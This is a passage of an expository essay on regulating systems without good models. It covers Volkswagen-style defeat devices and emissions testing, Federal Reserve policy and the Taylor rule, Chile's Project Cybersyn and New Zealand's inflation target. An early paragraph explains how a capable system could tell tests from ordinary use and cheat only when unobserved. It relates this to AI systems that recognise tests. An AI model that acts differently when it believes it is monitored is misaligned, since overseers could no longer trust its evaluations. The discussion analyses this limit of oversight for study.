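Soviet steel output was easier to check than potato output, because a furnace's size limits how much it can produce. According to a CIA report on the validity of Soviet economic statistics, Western experts visited plants with 40% of Soviet steel capacity in 1958 and 1959 and compared production records with what the plants could make. None of them reported falsification. Similarly, a car that cleans its exhaust with urea uses up the urea, so the amount its owner buys can be used to check whether the system is working.

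Penalties deter cheating by raising its expected cost. In the car example, suppose the software's cost of 5,000 consists of 500 to write it and 4,500 in expected fines, from a 5% chance of a 90,000 fine. If unannounced tests raise the chance of detection to 10%, the software's expected cost rises to 9,500, and honest improvement at 8,100 is cheaper even with the limit at 130.

A capable enough system could anticipate many of these checks. It might detect the extra weight of a portable analyser or identify a standard test route, and it could use extra urea when someone was likely to audit the tank. But these tricks all depend on distinguishing a test from ordinary use. A roadside instrument that measures the exhaust of passing cars gives the car almost nothing to detect. If the car cannot identify which journeys are monitored, only running clean on all of them guarantees a pass. The regulator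 therefore doesn't have to predict every trick, as long as its tests look like ordinary driving.

This reply is weaker for rare misbehaviour. Suppose 500,000 cars with identical software each make 1,000 journeys a year, cheat on one journey in 10,000, and pass a roadside sensor on one in 1,000. The sensors would take 500,000 readings a year, including about 50 bad ones that officials could easily blame on worn parts. Sampling offers even less protection against a single, irreversible action. It also fails if the system can influence the people who run the sensors, as happened in Ovruch. These limits also matter for AI systems that recognise tests.

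### Emissions testing since 2015

A week after its first notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its own tests, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports. The agency did not have to reveal the new driving patterns in advance.

In Europe, engineers had measured high NOx emissions on the road before the American study began, and ICCT (2014) assembled data from 97 trips in 15 diesel cars. But European limits then applied only in the laboratory, so a high reading on the road did not by itself break a rule. Since September 2017, new types of car have also had to pass a road test with a portable analyser. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, and regulators have since reduced that allowance in stages.

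The new tests and investigations found more cases. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder tested five Fiat Chrysler diesels on rollers and on the road (*On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*). The EPA accused Fiat Chrysler in 2017 of using undisclosed software, and the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2022. The engine maker Cummins agreed in 2023 to pay $1.675 billion over claims that included defeat devices in about 630,000 pickup trucks. ICCT (2020) still listed as an open question whether any defeat devices remained unidentified.

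In 2022 the European Court of Justice ruled that the software update Volkswagen installed in European cars to remove the original defeat device was also a defeat device. The update cleaned the exhaust fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33°C and the car was below 1,000 metres. The old European laboratory test ran at 20 to 30°C, within that range.

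## The Federal Reserve: steering an economy without an adequate model

Households, firms and investors adapt to what a central bank does, much as Volkswagen adapted its cars to the regulator's test, though usually without meaning to deceive anyone. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, tries to keep inflation at 2% and employment as high as the economy can sustain. Economists still disagree about how its decisions affect inflation and employment.

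### One lever and late readings

The Fed's main instrument is the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. A committee with twelve voting members normally sets it eight times a year. A higher rate makes other loans more expensive, so households and firms spend less and sellers find it harder to raise prices. Most of this effect takes a year or more to appear, and the delay varies.

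The committee's information also arrives late, and statisticians revise it. The first estimate of American growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, and the second was 4.3%, according to *Fed-Zinserhöhung im Dezember* (2026), an article on a German investors' site. Some data never arrive. In December 2025 the committee cut the rate without recent official reports on jobs or inflation, because the government had shut down for 43 days, according to The Independent's *Fed cuts interest rates but signals pause in further reductions* (2025). A year later, nobody could calculate the twelve-month rise in consumer prices for October because of the gap in the records, according to El Cronista's *Kevin Warsh y el fantasma de 2018* (2026).

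Economists can't measure two other quantities directly, so they estimate them from models. The *output gap* is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can produce without pushing inflation up, so a negative gap means spare capacity. The *neutral interest rate* is the rate that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. *Output gap uncertainty and real-time monetary policy*, by Grigoli, Herman and colleagues, finds that economists at the International Monetary Fund tend to overestimate spare capacity, especially in recessions, and that the uncertainty about a first estimate lasts for several years. In December 2025 Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said only that the Fed's rate was "within a broad range of estimates" of the neutral rate (Fox Business, *Fed cuts interest rates for third straight time*).

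The Fed is also limited by having a single instrument, the interest rate. If people suddenly spend less, inflation and employment both fall, and a lower rate raises both. If oil becomes scarce, inflation rises while employment falls, and any change in the rate improves one but worsens the other. By Ashby's law, the Fed lacks the variety to cancel both effects.

### The Taylor rule

Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a simple formula for the rate:

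*i* = *r*∗ + π + 0.5(π − π∗) + 0.5*y*

Here *i* is the federal funds rate, π is inflation, π∗ is the inflation target and *y* is the output gap. The neutral rate *r*∗ is a *real* rate, meaning the rate minus inflation. Taylor set *r*∗ and π∗ at 2%. If inflation is 6% and the gap is zero, the rule prescribes 2 + 6 + 2, or 10%. If the committee wrongly believes that output is 4% below capacity, the rule prescribes 8%.

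That error removes all the restraint. At 6% inflation, a 10% rate is a real rate of 4%, twice the neutral rate, while an 8% rate is a real rate of 2%, which is neutral and so does not slow the economy. If the committee keeps misreading the gap by the same amount, inflation can stay at 6% indefinitely even though the committee follows the rule exactly. The thermometer that read two degrees too high had the same effect on the caretaker's workshop.

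Taylor found that the formula closely matched the Fed's decisions from 1987 to 1992, except after the stock market crash of 1987, when the Fed cut rates. He also cited a comparison across nine economic models, in which rules that responded to prices and output did better than rules that responded to the exchange rate or the money supply. But he did not want anyone to follow his formula mechanically. A committee has to judge, for example, whether a rise in prices is temporary, and he thought that judgement would be difficult to reduce to algebra.

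The formula satisfies the *Taylor principle* that the interest rate must rise by more than inflation does. Suppose inflation falls by half a point over the following year for each point the real rate is above neutral. If the Fed raises its rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation, the real rate rises by half a point, and the excess inflation shrinks by a quarter each year. If it raises its rate by only 0.8 points, the real rate falls by 0.2 points and the excess grows by 10% a year. With a 2% target and inflation starting at 3%, inflation after five years would be about 2.2% in the first case and 3.6% in the second, even though the Fed would have raised its rate every year in the second case.

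### The inflation of the 1970s

American consumer prices rose by little more than 1% a year in the early 1960s, by about 12% during 1974 and by about 13% during 1979. Economists have two main explanations for the Fed's role in this rise in inflation.

One explanation is that the Fed reacted too weakly to expected inflation. Clarida, Gali and Gertler (1998), in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability*, estimated the rule the Fed had in effect followed before and after Paul Volcker became chair in 1979. According to NBER's summary of their work, *Sound Monetary Policy Supports a Healthy Economy* (1998), the Fed before Volcker often raised its interest rate by less than expected inflation had risen. Under such a rule, inflation can rise merely because people expect it to. The expectation lowers the real interest rate, cheaper borrowing increases spending, and firms then raise their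 prices.

The other explanation is that the Fed misjudged the economy's capacity. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, objected that the first explanation relied on data the committee did not have at the time. He used the forecasts the Fed's staff prepared for its meetings from 1966 to 1995. On that evidence, the committee reacted strongly to expected inflation both before and after 1979. Its mistake before 1979 was responding too eagerly to an output gap it believed to be large.

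*Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002) finds that, compared with later estimates of the output gap, the government's estimates at the time overstated spare capacity by about two percentage points in 1969 and more than ten in 1975. Economists had been slow to recognise that productivity growth had slowed. These errors lower the interest rate that the Taylor rule prescribes by about one point for 1969 and more than five for 1975. With the figures then available, the rule would have prescribed roughly what the Fed did. In the arithmetic above, a committee that always estimated the gap ten points too low would end up with 12% inflation.

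Mavroeidis (2007), in *Testing for indeterminacy in U.S. monetary policy*, retested the first explanation with statistical methods designed for data that contain little information about the rule. He again found a weak response before 1979, but he used the same revised data as Clarida and colleagues, so his test does not resolve Orphanides's objection. For the years after 1979, he could not rule out that the response was still weak. He suggests this may be because successful policy leaves too little predictable movement in inflation to estimate the rule. The X-15's autopilot had a similar problem in quiet flight.

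The two explanations are partly compatible. A committee that sees a great deal of spare capacity will expect inflation to fall, so a strong response to its own forecast can look weak compared with the inflation that follows. But if the Fed was merely too timid, a firmer rule would have prevented the inflation, whereas if Orphanides is right, Taylor's rule would have produced much the same result. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009), in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, point out that the rule would then be a problematic guide to good policy. Orphanides's account also suggests that confidence in a false model did more damage than admitting ignorance would have, because a committee that ignored its estimate of spare capacity and responded only to inflation would have set higher rates.

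### The disinflation after 1979

In October 1979 Volcker's committee announced that it would control the quantity of money and let interest rates move as far as that required. It eased in the spring of 1980, during a short recession, and then tightened again. The federal funds rate passed 19% in 1981. Inflation fell below 4% by the end of 1982, but unemployment reached 10.8%.

Unemployment averaged 7.1% in 1980, then 7.6%, 9.7%, 9.6% and 7.5% in the next four years. If 6% was the normal rate, the excess adds up to 11.5 percentage points over the five years. In a labour force of about 110 million, that is more than 12 million person-years of unemployment. The total is uncertain because the normal rate is another quantity that nobody can observe.

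The committee was able to bring inflation down without settling why it had risen. It knew it had to tighten monetary policy, and it kept policy tight until inflation slowed. It could not predict how much unemployment this would cause. Some of that unemployment probably arose because firms and workers doubted that the Fed would persist. They had seen it retreat before, so many continued to set prices and wages as if high inflation would last.

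### When stabilisation makes things worse

Friedman had worked out in the early 1950s how accurate a policy must be to do any good. Let σ*x* be the typical size of the economy's fluctuations without the policy, σ*y* the typical size of the policy's own effects, and ρ the correlation between the two. The variance of the result is

σ*x*² + σ*y*² + 2ρσ*x*σ*y*

A perfectly timed policy has ρ = −1. Suppose lags and bad data weaken the correlation to −0.4, so the policy still tends to push in the right direction. If its effects are as large as the original fluctuations, the variance is 1 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.2 times what it would have been without the policy. If its effects are only 0.4 times as large as those fluctuations, the variance falls to 0.84 times its no-policy level.

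Friedman concluded that the central bank should stop trying to steer the economy and make the money supply grow at a constant rate. That advice depends on a steady relation between money and spending, which became unreliable in the early 1980s. In 1982 the Fed stopped giving the money supply a central role in its policy.

A. W. Phillips, a New Zealand engineer who became an economist in London, was more hopeful about feedback. In 1954 he applied the methods of control engineering to a model economy. Like the first cruise control, a policy that responded in proportion to the shortfall in output left some of the shortfall in place. Adding a response to the accumulated shortfall, known as integral action, removed the remainder but tended to make output swing. Responding also to how fast output was changing damped the swings. In a 1957 paper, Phillips found that the right mix of these responses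 depended heavily on the exact form of the lags, which economists had not measured well.

William Brainard (1967) showed how uncertainty about a policy instrument's effect changes the best policy. Suppose the Fed wants to lower inflation by one point. Each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point on average, but the true effect typically differs from that by a quarter of a point. If the Fed ignores the uncertainty, it raises the rate by two points, and the average squared miss is 0.25. Raising the rate by only 1.6 points reduces the average squared miss to 0.20, because a smaller move reduces the unpredictable part of the effect.

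Brainard's argument supports caution in responding to doubtful information about the output gap. Orphanides, Porter and colleagues (1999) tested this in the Fed's model of the economy in *Errors in the Measurement of the Output Gap*. Realistic measurement errors made policy perform substantially worse, and responding less to the gap recovered some of the loss, though ignoring the gap entirely was usually not best. Caution about inflation is limited by the Taylor principle, which the Fed violates if it raises interest rates less than one for one with inflation. Later researchers also found that a central bank may do better to respond more strongly when it doesn't know how persistent inflation is.

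### The Lucas critique

Brainard treated the economy's response as uncertain but independent of the policy. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that a new policy can change that response, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect.

Suppose inflation equals expected inflation plus half the output gap. For many years inflation averages 2% and people expect 2%, so inflation is 4% whenever output is 4% above capacity. A government might conclude that it can keep output 4% above capacity permanently in exchange for two extra points of inflation. When it tries, inflation is 4% in the first year. People then expect 4%, so inflation rises to 6%, and the following year to 8%.

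The records were accurate, but collecting more of them under the old policy would not have helped, because people's expectations had hardly changed. This is the *Lucas critique*, which is closely related to Goodhart's law. By contrast, a thermostat's designer can measure how fast a house loses heat and then choose any setting, because heat loss does not depend on expectations about future settings.

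Economists responded by putting expectations into their models. Seven of the nine models that Taylor cited assume *rational expectations*, which means that people in the model make forecasts as good as the model's own. This assumption lets economists calculate how behaviour would change under a new rule, but it implies that ordinary people know things that central banks do not. If people learn slowly instead, the same rule can have quite different effects.

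### Rules that work in several models

When economists cannot agree on a model, they can look for a rule that works tolerably in all the competing models. Suppose raising the real interest rate by one point lowers inflation over the next year by half a point in one model and by 1.5 points in a rival model. The best rule for the first model raises the real rate by two points for each point of excess inflation, which removes the excess within a year. In the rival model, the same rule turns a one-point excess into a two-point shortfall after one year and a four-point excess after two. A rule that raises the real rate by only one point for each point of excess halves the deviation each year in both models, although it overshoots the target each time in the rival model.

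Andrew Levin, Volker Wieland and John Williams (1999) tested interest-rate rules in four models of the American economy. In each model, simple rules that responded to inflation, the output gap and the previous interest rate did nearly as well as far more complicated ones. A complicated rule tuned for one model could perform badly in another. In a 2003 follow-up, rules that relied on long-range inflation forecasts were among those that failed.

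The most reliable simple rules adjusted the previous quarter's rate instead of calculating a new one from scratch. This is close to integral action. A committee that keeps raising its rate while inflation is too high does not need to know the neutral rate, just as the caretaker did not need to know the heater's power. Such a rule can overshoot when lags are long, as Phillips had found.

Agreement among models protects a central bank only against mistakes that the models do not share. In the early 1970s, a wide range of models would have shared the same overestimate of the economy's capacity.

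### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

In 2020 the Fed adopted a new framework after a decade in which inflation had mostly been too low. It planned to let inflation run moderately above 2% for a time after periods below it, and to stop treating low unemployment by itself as a reason to raise rates. In December 2021 its officials expected inflation of 2.6% for 2022, but it was nearly 6% by the Fed's preferred measure, the price index for consumer spending.

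The Fed kept its rate near zero until March 2022, partly because officials had expected the inflation to pass once factories and ports recovered from the pandemic. It then raised the rate to between 5.25% and 5.5% by July 2023. With inflation above 6% and no output gap, Taylor's formula would have given a rate above 10%. Yet consumer price inflation fell from 9.1% in June 2022 to 3.4% at the end of 2023, while unemployment stayed below 4%. The economist Lawrence Summers had estimated in 2022 that lowering inflation would take about five years of unemployment above 5%.

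Some of the inflation evidently faded as supplies recovered, so the officials were partly right about the cause but wrong about the timing. Higher rates and the public's confidence that inflation would return to normal probably also helped. Economists have not settled how much each contributed, but the Fed could keep raising rates until inflation fell without knowing this.

British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, and the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, to review its forecasting. His report, published in April 2024, found that the Bank's forecasts had deteriorated in much the same way as those of other central banks. It also found that the Bank's software was out of date and that its main model had serious shortcomings, which staff worked around with ad hoc adjustments. Bernanke recommended better models, more systematic study of past errors, and less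 emphasis on a single central forecast. He also recommended publishing alternative scenarios, so that the public could see how the Bank would act if its main assumptions proved wrong.

The Fed finished its own review in August 2025, keeping the 2% target but dropping the plan to make up for past low inflation. The 2020 framework had suited an economy with persistently low inflation and interest rates. Like a rule tuned to one model, it was less useful when conditions changed.

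### The position in late 2026

In December 2025 the Fed cut its rate to between 3.5% and 3.75%, and officials forecast inflation of 2.4% for 2026 (CBS News, *Federal Reserve lowers its benchmark interest rate by 0.25 percentage points*, 2025). El Cronista reports that by October 2026 inflation was 3.8%, or 3.3% without food and energy. The causes included tariffs, higher energy prices from the American war with Iran, and heavy spending on AI data centres. In September the Fed raised its rate for the first time in three years, to between 3.75% and 4%.

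These figures bear on the Taylor principle because the Fed had raised its rate by a quarter of a point while inflation had risen by a full point. When the Fed made its December 2025 cut, the latest inflation figure was 2.8%, so a rate of about 3.6% was a real rate of about 0.8%. In October 2026, a rate of about 3.9% was a real rate of about 0.1%. A defender of the Fed could reply that expected inflation matters more than past inflation. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for July record that *inflation compensation*, the extra return that investors demand to cover expected inflation, moved little as oil prices rose. By late October, however, a "vast majority" of officials worried that inflation could persist even if its immediate causes faded, according to WFTV's *Fed minutes* (2026).

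The committee's main disagreement is again about capacity. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, argues that rising productivity may let the economy grow faster without as much inflation. Some of his colleagues think that demand is starting to drive prices up, as Geo News' *Fed keeps rates unchanged as strong growth and stubborn inflation complicate outlook* (2026) reports. The interest rate that the Taylor rule prescribes depends on how far output is from capacity. Zanghieri, in *La Fed doit trouver un équilibre délicat*, expects Fed officials to put the neutral rate at 3.25% to 3.5%, or at least 1.25% after subtracting inflation. With a real neutral rate of 1.25%, inflation of 3.3% and no output gap, the rule prescribes a rate of 5.2%. It would prescribe the actual rate of 3.9% only if output were about 2.6% below capacity.

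How well interest rates restrain spending is also disputed. An economist quoted in KJZZ's *Fed holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains stubborn* (2026) says that AI companies "don't care what interest rate they have to pay". At the time, mortgage rates had reached 7.4% and housing was in a slump. Warsh argues in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Reserve Keeps Rates Unchanged Despite Elevated Inflation* (2026) that higher rates will restrain technology firms more as they borrow more to build data centres. If he is wrong, the Fed can offset their spending only by restraining home buyers and other borrowers more.

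In October most voting members wanted to see the effects of the September rate rise before acting again, but two voted for an immediate increase. Some who favoured an immediate increase warned that delay might require "a larger and more disruptive tightening later", according to The Standard's *'Almost all' Fed policymakers saw further interest rate hikes as likely*. In early December, economists widely expected a rise at that month's meeting and another in early 2027, according to International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026).

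### How an economy differs from an amplifier

Without an adequate model, central banks mostly rely on feedback. They change the interest rate in small steps, watch inflation, and then continue or reverse course. This works when they know which way the rate pushes inflation, can move the rate far enough, and face inflation that builds up over months rather than minutes. They can also reverse a mistaken rate change, but they can't give people back the years of work lost in a recession.

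Partial models help mainly with the lag between a policy change and its effect. Without a forecast, a central bank would respond to every jump in oil prices, and much of the effect would arrive after the jump had faded. But a model that wrongly predicts a quick fall in inflation gives officials a reason to wait, as the forecasts of December 2021 show. A central bank therefore needs some rule for abandoning its forecast when actual inflation keeps departing from it.

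Black's valves amplified in the same way whatever the engineers planned to do next. In *Macroeconomic Modeling for Monetary Policy Evaluation* (Galí and Gertler, 2007), by contrast, the effect of the Fed's current rate depends significantly on what people expect the Fed to do later. If investors believe that the Fed will keep raising its rate, they push up long-term rates at once, and borrowers feel the effect early. If investors doubt it, the Fed has to do more to get the same effect.

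The Fed's power over the economy therefore depends partly on how well other people understand the Fed. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed minutes*, explains that Warsh gives little guidance about future decisions and submits no forecast of his own because he thinks forecasts can lock officials into one approach. WFTV reports that his colleague Christopher Waller wanted a half-point interest rate rise in December 2026, partly because investors without clearer guidance would not know whether a quarter-point rise would be followed by another in January.

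## Cybersyn and New Zealand's inflation target: who chooses the goal

The Fed chose its own inflation target. A 1977 US law requires it to pursue stable prices, maximum employment and moderate long-term interest rates, and in 2012 its committee defined stable prices as 2% inflation. Choosing that target was a separate task from meeting it, and even a perfect record of meeting it would not show that 2% was a good choice.

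The caretaker's rule for the workshop heater, for example, would work just as well for 12°C or 24°C as for 20°C. Suppose people in the workshop work best at 17°C. The caretaker's records wouldn't show this, because they contain only temperatures and dial settings. Good regulation also makes the better setting harder to discover, because people in a room that is always at 20°C can't find out how they would work at 17°C.

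### Chile's plan for a control room

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970 with just over a third of the vote and a programme of peaceful change to socialism. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, by the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, and it needed a way to manage them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, wrote to ask for advice from Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to managing firms. Beer arrived in November 1971 and proposed the system that became Project Cybersyn.

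Factories would send production figures every day by *telex*, a network of typewriters that exchanged messages over telephone lines and other links. Beer could get time on only one mainframe computer, but the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines that the previous government had bought but never installed.

The computer would then filter the figures. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer uses ratios to make a cement works comparable with a textile mill. Suppose a plant makes 600 tons a day, could make 800 with its present equipment and supplies, and could make 1,000 if managers removed the known bottlenecks. Its productivity is 600/800, or 0.75. Its *latency*, the share of its potential it could achieve now, is 800/1,000, or 0.8. Multiplying the two gives its overall performance, 0.6. A program compared each new ratio with a forecast and estimated whether a change was a passing anomaly,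 a lasting step or the start of a trend. It reported only significant changes, so that officials could stop reading thick printed reports based on monthly or yearly data.

Beer also planned a simulator for testing economic policies and an operations room for making decisions. In the room, seven people would sit in swivel chairs and use buttons in the armrests to choose what the wall screens displayed.

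### The viable system model

The design followed Beer's *viable system model*, his account of what any organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. The model has five functions: units that do the work, coordination that stops them from disrupting one another, managers who run the whole from day to day, planners who watch the outside world and the future, and a top level that settles policy. Each working unit contains the same five functions, so a factory fits inside an industrial sector just as the sector fits inside the economy.

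Beer used this nesting to satisfy Ashby's law. No ministry has enough variety to respond to everything that happens in hundreds of factories, so each level has to solve most of its own problems and pass up only the rest. A factory's managers would receive a warning first and have an agreed time to solve the problem. If they failed, the warning would go to the level above.

For example, suppose 400 factories each send ten figures a day, and the program flags one in a hundred as significant. That reduces 4,000 figures to 40 warnings. If the factories settle 36 of them in time, the other four go to the sector committees. If the committees settle three of those, one reaches the national level, where officials can do their job without understanding any factory.

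They do depend on whoever decided what to measure. A problem that affects none of the ten figures produces no warning at any level. In Chile, operations researchers had to study every nationalised enterprise, choose its indicators and set the acceptable range for each. This work was far from complete when the first trial results came out in March 1972.

### What ran and what did not

Only the telex network was heavily used. In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike intended to stop the economy and prepare the way for a coup. The government set up a command centre with 20 telex machines and used the network to find out which roads were open, keep track of its trucks, and direct fuel and raw materials to where people most needed them. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day.

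Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive the strike. That seems reasonable, but the strike ended in November only after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet, so how much the network contributed is uncertain. The strike also tested communication between people much more than it tested Beer's filter, because officials knew what the problem was and needed current information about trucks and roads.

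The filter had limited use. Medina (2006), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, reports that by May 1973 about a quarter of the nationalised enterprises, earning roughly half of the sector's revenue, had some connection to the system. Berrisford, in *Beer's ideas*, repeats a story about a cement-plant manager who received a warning of a coal shortage days after he had solved it. We can't tell from one story how often this happened, but daily reporting is of little use if the analysis takes days.

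Allende visited a prototype of the operations room at the end of 1972, but nobody ever ran the economy from it, and the simulator remained experimental. During another truck strike in August 1973, the network again located trucks and open roads, but it could not stop attacks on the trucks. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died in the presidential palace.

Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the project "a masterful branding effort". Beer urged the government to feature it in propaganda, and the description fits the unused room better than the telex network. The coup ended the project before most of it worked, so Cybersyn is not evidence for or against cybernetic planning. The strike supports only the narrower conclusion that fast communication helps a government in an emergency when everyone in charge agrees on the immediate goal.

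### "The people" at the top level

Beer later described explaining his model to Allende in November 1971, drawing it level by level on a sheet of paper. When he reached the top, he was about to say that this was the president, but Allende first leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

Critics thought the system would increase the government's power, and Chile's opposition compared it to surveillance. Beer replied that he was devolving power, since factories heard about their own problems first and the government heard only about those they could not solve. But that protection came from an agreement about who received which message, and a later government could have used the same machines to send every figure straight to the capital.

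The systems theorist Werner Ulrich raised a deeper objection in *A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason* (1981). Beer's model explains how an organisation can stay viable, but it gives members no means of debating what the organisation is for. A dictator could use it as effectively as an elected president. A defender of Beer can reply that a telephone network has the same fault, and that parliament and voters should choose the goals. That reply is fair, but it implies that Allende's remark described a political hope rather than a feature of the system.

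"The people" also disagreed with one another. The striking truck owners were Chileans too, and they wanted the government's plan to fail. Better regulation of factory output could not settle a conflict over who should own the factories. After the strike, Flores similarly concluded that Cybersyn could not deal with inflation, the lack of foreign credit, hoarding or the threat of violence.

Beer drew the opposite lesson and wanted to extend cybernetics to distribution and consumption. He also proposed that workers control the system and model their own factories, because he thought nobody knew a plant better than the people who spent their lives in it. Workers would then have had a say in which quantities mattered, which is closer to choosing goals than receiving warnings first is. The proposal still left open who would decide between one factory's goals and another's.

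### How New Zealand got a number

New Zealand's government had to decide on only one figure, compared with thousands for Chile's. New Zealand's inflation had run at about 10% to 15% a year since the early 1970s. McDermott and Williams recount in *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*, a central bank speech, that governments had repeatedly tightened monetary policy and then relented when output and employment suffered. In 1986 Roger Douglas, the finance minister, asked officials for a framework that would be harder for politicians to undo.

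Accounts of the first target differ. Marginal Revolution's *How New Zealand invented inflation targeting* (2025) describes Douglas announcing on television that he wanted inflation of "around 0 or 0 to 1 percent". The Reserve Bank then added a percentage point to the top of the range because the price index overstated inflation, which gave 0 to 2%. Michael Reddell, who headed the Bank's monetary policy unit, recalled that the range emerged "more by osmosis than by ministerial sign-off". But Brash, the Bank's governor at the time of the 1989 Act, wrote in *Inflation targeting in New Zealand, 1988-2000* (2000) that Douglas made it clear to the Bank in early April 1988 that it should reach 0 to 2%. Douglas told Reuters, for *The mouse that roared* (2023), "I just announced it was gonna be 2%, and it sort of stuck."

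The exact range, whoever fixed it, was based more on a minister's public statement and a correction for biased data than on a comparison of how people would fare at 1%, 3% or 5% inflation. McDermott and Williams call it primarily a communications device, a way to convince the public that the campaign against inflation would continue. It could do that even if it wasn't the best possible number, because firms that believed in the target would raise prices and wages more slowly.

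### Choosing the target and pursuing it

The Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which came into force in February 1990, "completely re-wrote" the Bank's charter (Sherwin, 1999, *Mr Sherwin discusses the origins of New Zealand’s inflation targeting regime*). Lawmakers had often revised the Bank's goals in the decades after its foundation in 1934 (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2012). The Bank had recently had to pursue production, trade, full employment and stable prices together, but the new Act made price stability its only goal.

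The minister and the governor then had to sign a *Policy Targets Agreement* defining price stability in numbers. The governor decided how to achieve it, published the reasoning, and could lose the job for inadequate performance. According to a central bank speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), this design owed more to Harvard Business School than to the monetarists of Chicago. New Zealand was reforming its whole public sector on the principle that managers should be free to manage and be held accountable for the results.

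Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer supplied the usual terms for such arrangements in 1994. A central bank has *goal independence* if it can choose its own objectives, and *instrument independence* if it can choose how to pursue its objectives. New Zealand gave its bank instrument independence and left the choice of goal to elected politicians. The Fed has instrument independence and also some goal independence, because it set the numerical target itself, based on Congress's general wording.

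An episode in the late 1990s shows the division at work. From 1997 the Bank steered by an index that combined interest rates with the exchange rate. It later judged that this had probably deepened a fall in output, so in March 1999 it switched to setting a single interest rate. The target remained as it was. Changes to the goal came through the agreements with ministers or through legislation:

| Year | Change |
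|---|---|
| 1990 | Inflation of 0 to 2% |
| 1996 | Range widened to 0 to 3%, as a new coalition government preferred |
| 1999 | Bank to avoid unnecessary swings in output, interest rates and the exchange rate |
| 2002 | Range raised to 1 to 3%, on average over the medium term |
| 2012 | Bank to focus on the 2% midpoint |
| 2018–19 | Employment added to the mandate |
| 2023 | A new government removes the employment goal |

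The division is less clear than the terms suggest. McDermott and Williams acknowledge that changes to the agreements tended to reflect what the Bank was already doing. The early agreements also excused deviations caused by certain outside shocks, and the Bank itself calculated the size of those effects. It found the calculation increasingly hard and knew that critics could accuse it of adjusting the figures to meet its goal. Even an honest regulator has an endogenous sensor if it helps to measure its own success.

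### What hitting the target left out

Inflation was within the target range by 1991 and stayed there until June 1995, when bad weather raised fruit and vegetable prices. The policy had succeeded by that measure, but the inflation figures did not show unemployment, which had reached about 11% in 1991. Cuts in public spending and the wider economic reforms contributed to that unemployment, so it can't all be attributed to the target. The Bank gradually learned that keeping inflation within such a narrow range probably required undesirably large swings in the rest of the economy.

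Choosing a range therefore requires knowledge of effects that the regulator can ignore when it only has to hold inflation steady. It also requires weighing conflicting goals. Suppose one policy returns inflation to its range within a year but raises unemployment by two percentage points, while another takes three years and raises unemployment by half a point. An economic model might predict both results accurately, but someone would still have to decide how much extra unemployment to accept for a faster return.

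In 2002, politicians and industry representatives complained that the low target was holding back growth. The Bank doubted that monetary policy had much influence on growth in the long run. But after twelve years of pursuing an inflation target, it had no clear evidence that average inflation of 2% would be better or worse for growth than 1.5%.

Some side effects of an inflation target appear only in a crisis, so years of inflation close to 2% in a calm economy would not reveal them. Quiggin (2024), in *Low inflation targeting is such a dubious idea*, objects that a low target leaves central banks little room to cut interest rates before they reach zero. If the real neutral rate is 1%, a 2% target implies a normal interest rate of about 3%, and a 4% target implies about 5%. In the financial crisis, New Zealand's central bank was able to cut its rate by 5.75 points between June 2008 and June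 2009 because it started from 8.25%. Quiggin adds that economists have no consensus on whether 4% inflation would noticeably harm households, although most of those in a 2017 American survey agreed that a higher target would help in recessions.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics, warned that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a machine that learned to conduct a war by playing war games. If the scoring did not match the country's real aims, the machine might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival, and this would become more likely as its play improved.

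The warning applies only when nobody can interfere in time. New Zealand's governments could revise the inflation target, and did, so they could start with a rough number and learn from the results. People who choose a goal they can't later change need to foresee its results.

### Judging a goal by living with it

People may not need a theory to choose a goal if they can try it and see whether they like the outcome. A family can discover that 65°F is too warm without knowing anything about furnaces. Beer designed a device called Cyberfolk on this principle. Households would have a dial to turn towards happiness or unhappiness while watching a political broadcast, and a meter would display the total to the politicians and the public. Cyberfolk never went into use.

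Such a dial would show that people were unhappy but not why. New Zealanders had the same difficulty in 2007, when high household debt, rising house prices and a strong currency led to another inquiry into monetary policy. The Bank argued that the remedies probably lay elsewhere, and the government left the target unchanged. People who live with an outcome can tell whether they want it to continue, but they need some idea of what caused it to know which setpoint to change.

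A harder problem arises if the system changes what people want. Suppose workers judge the workshop's temperature by how far it is from what they are used to, and each year they get used to half of the remaining difference. When the caretaker raises the setting from 20°C to 24°C, the workshop is at first four degrees warmer than what feels normal to them. After five years the difference is about an eighth of a degree, and hardly any workers complain when surveyed. Equally few would complain if the caretaker had chosen 16°C. Their approval is sincere, but it no longer helps anyone choose between the two settings.

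Low inflation may shape people's preferences in a similar way. McDermott and Williams mention, as a sign of success, that most of the Bank's recent graduate recruits had never known anything but low and stable inflation. Those recruits could not compare it with an alternative from their own experience. Older New Zealanders could, and anyone can look at countries with different targets, so this effect on preferences is limited.

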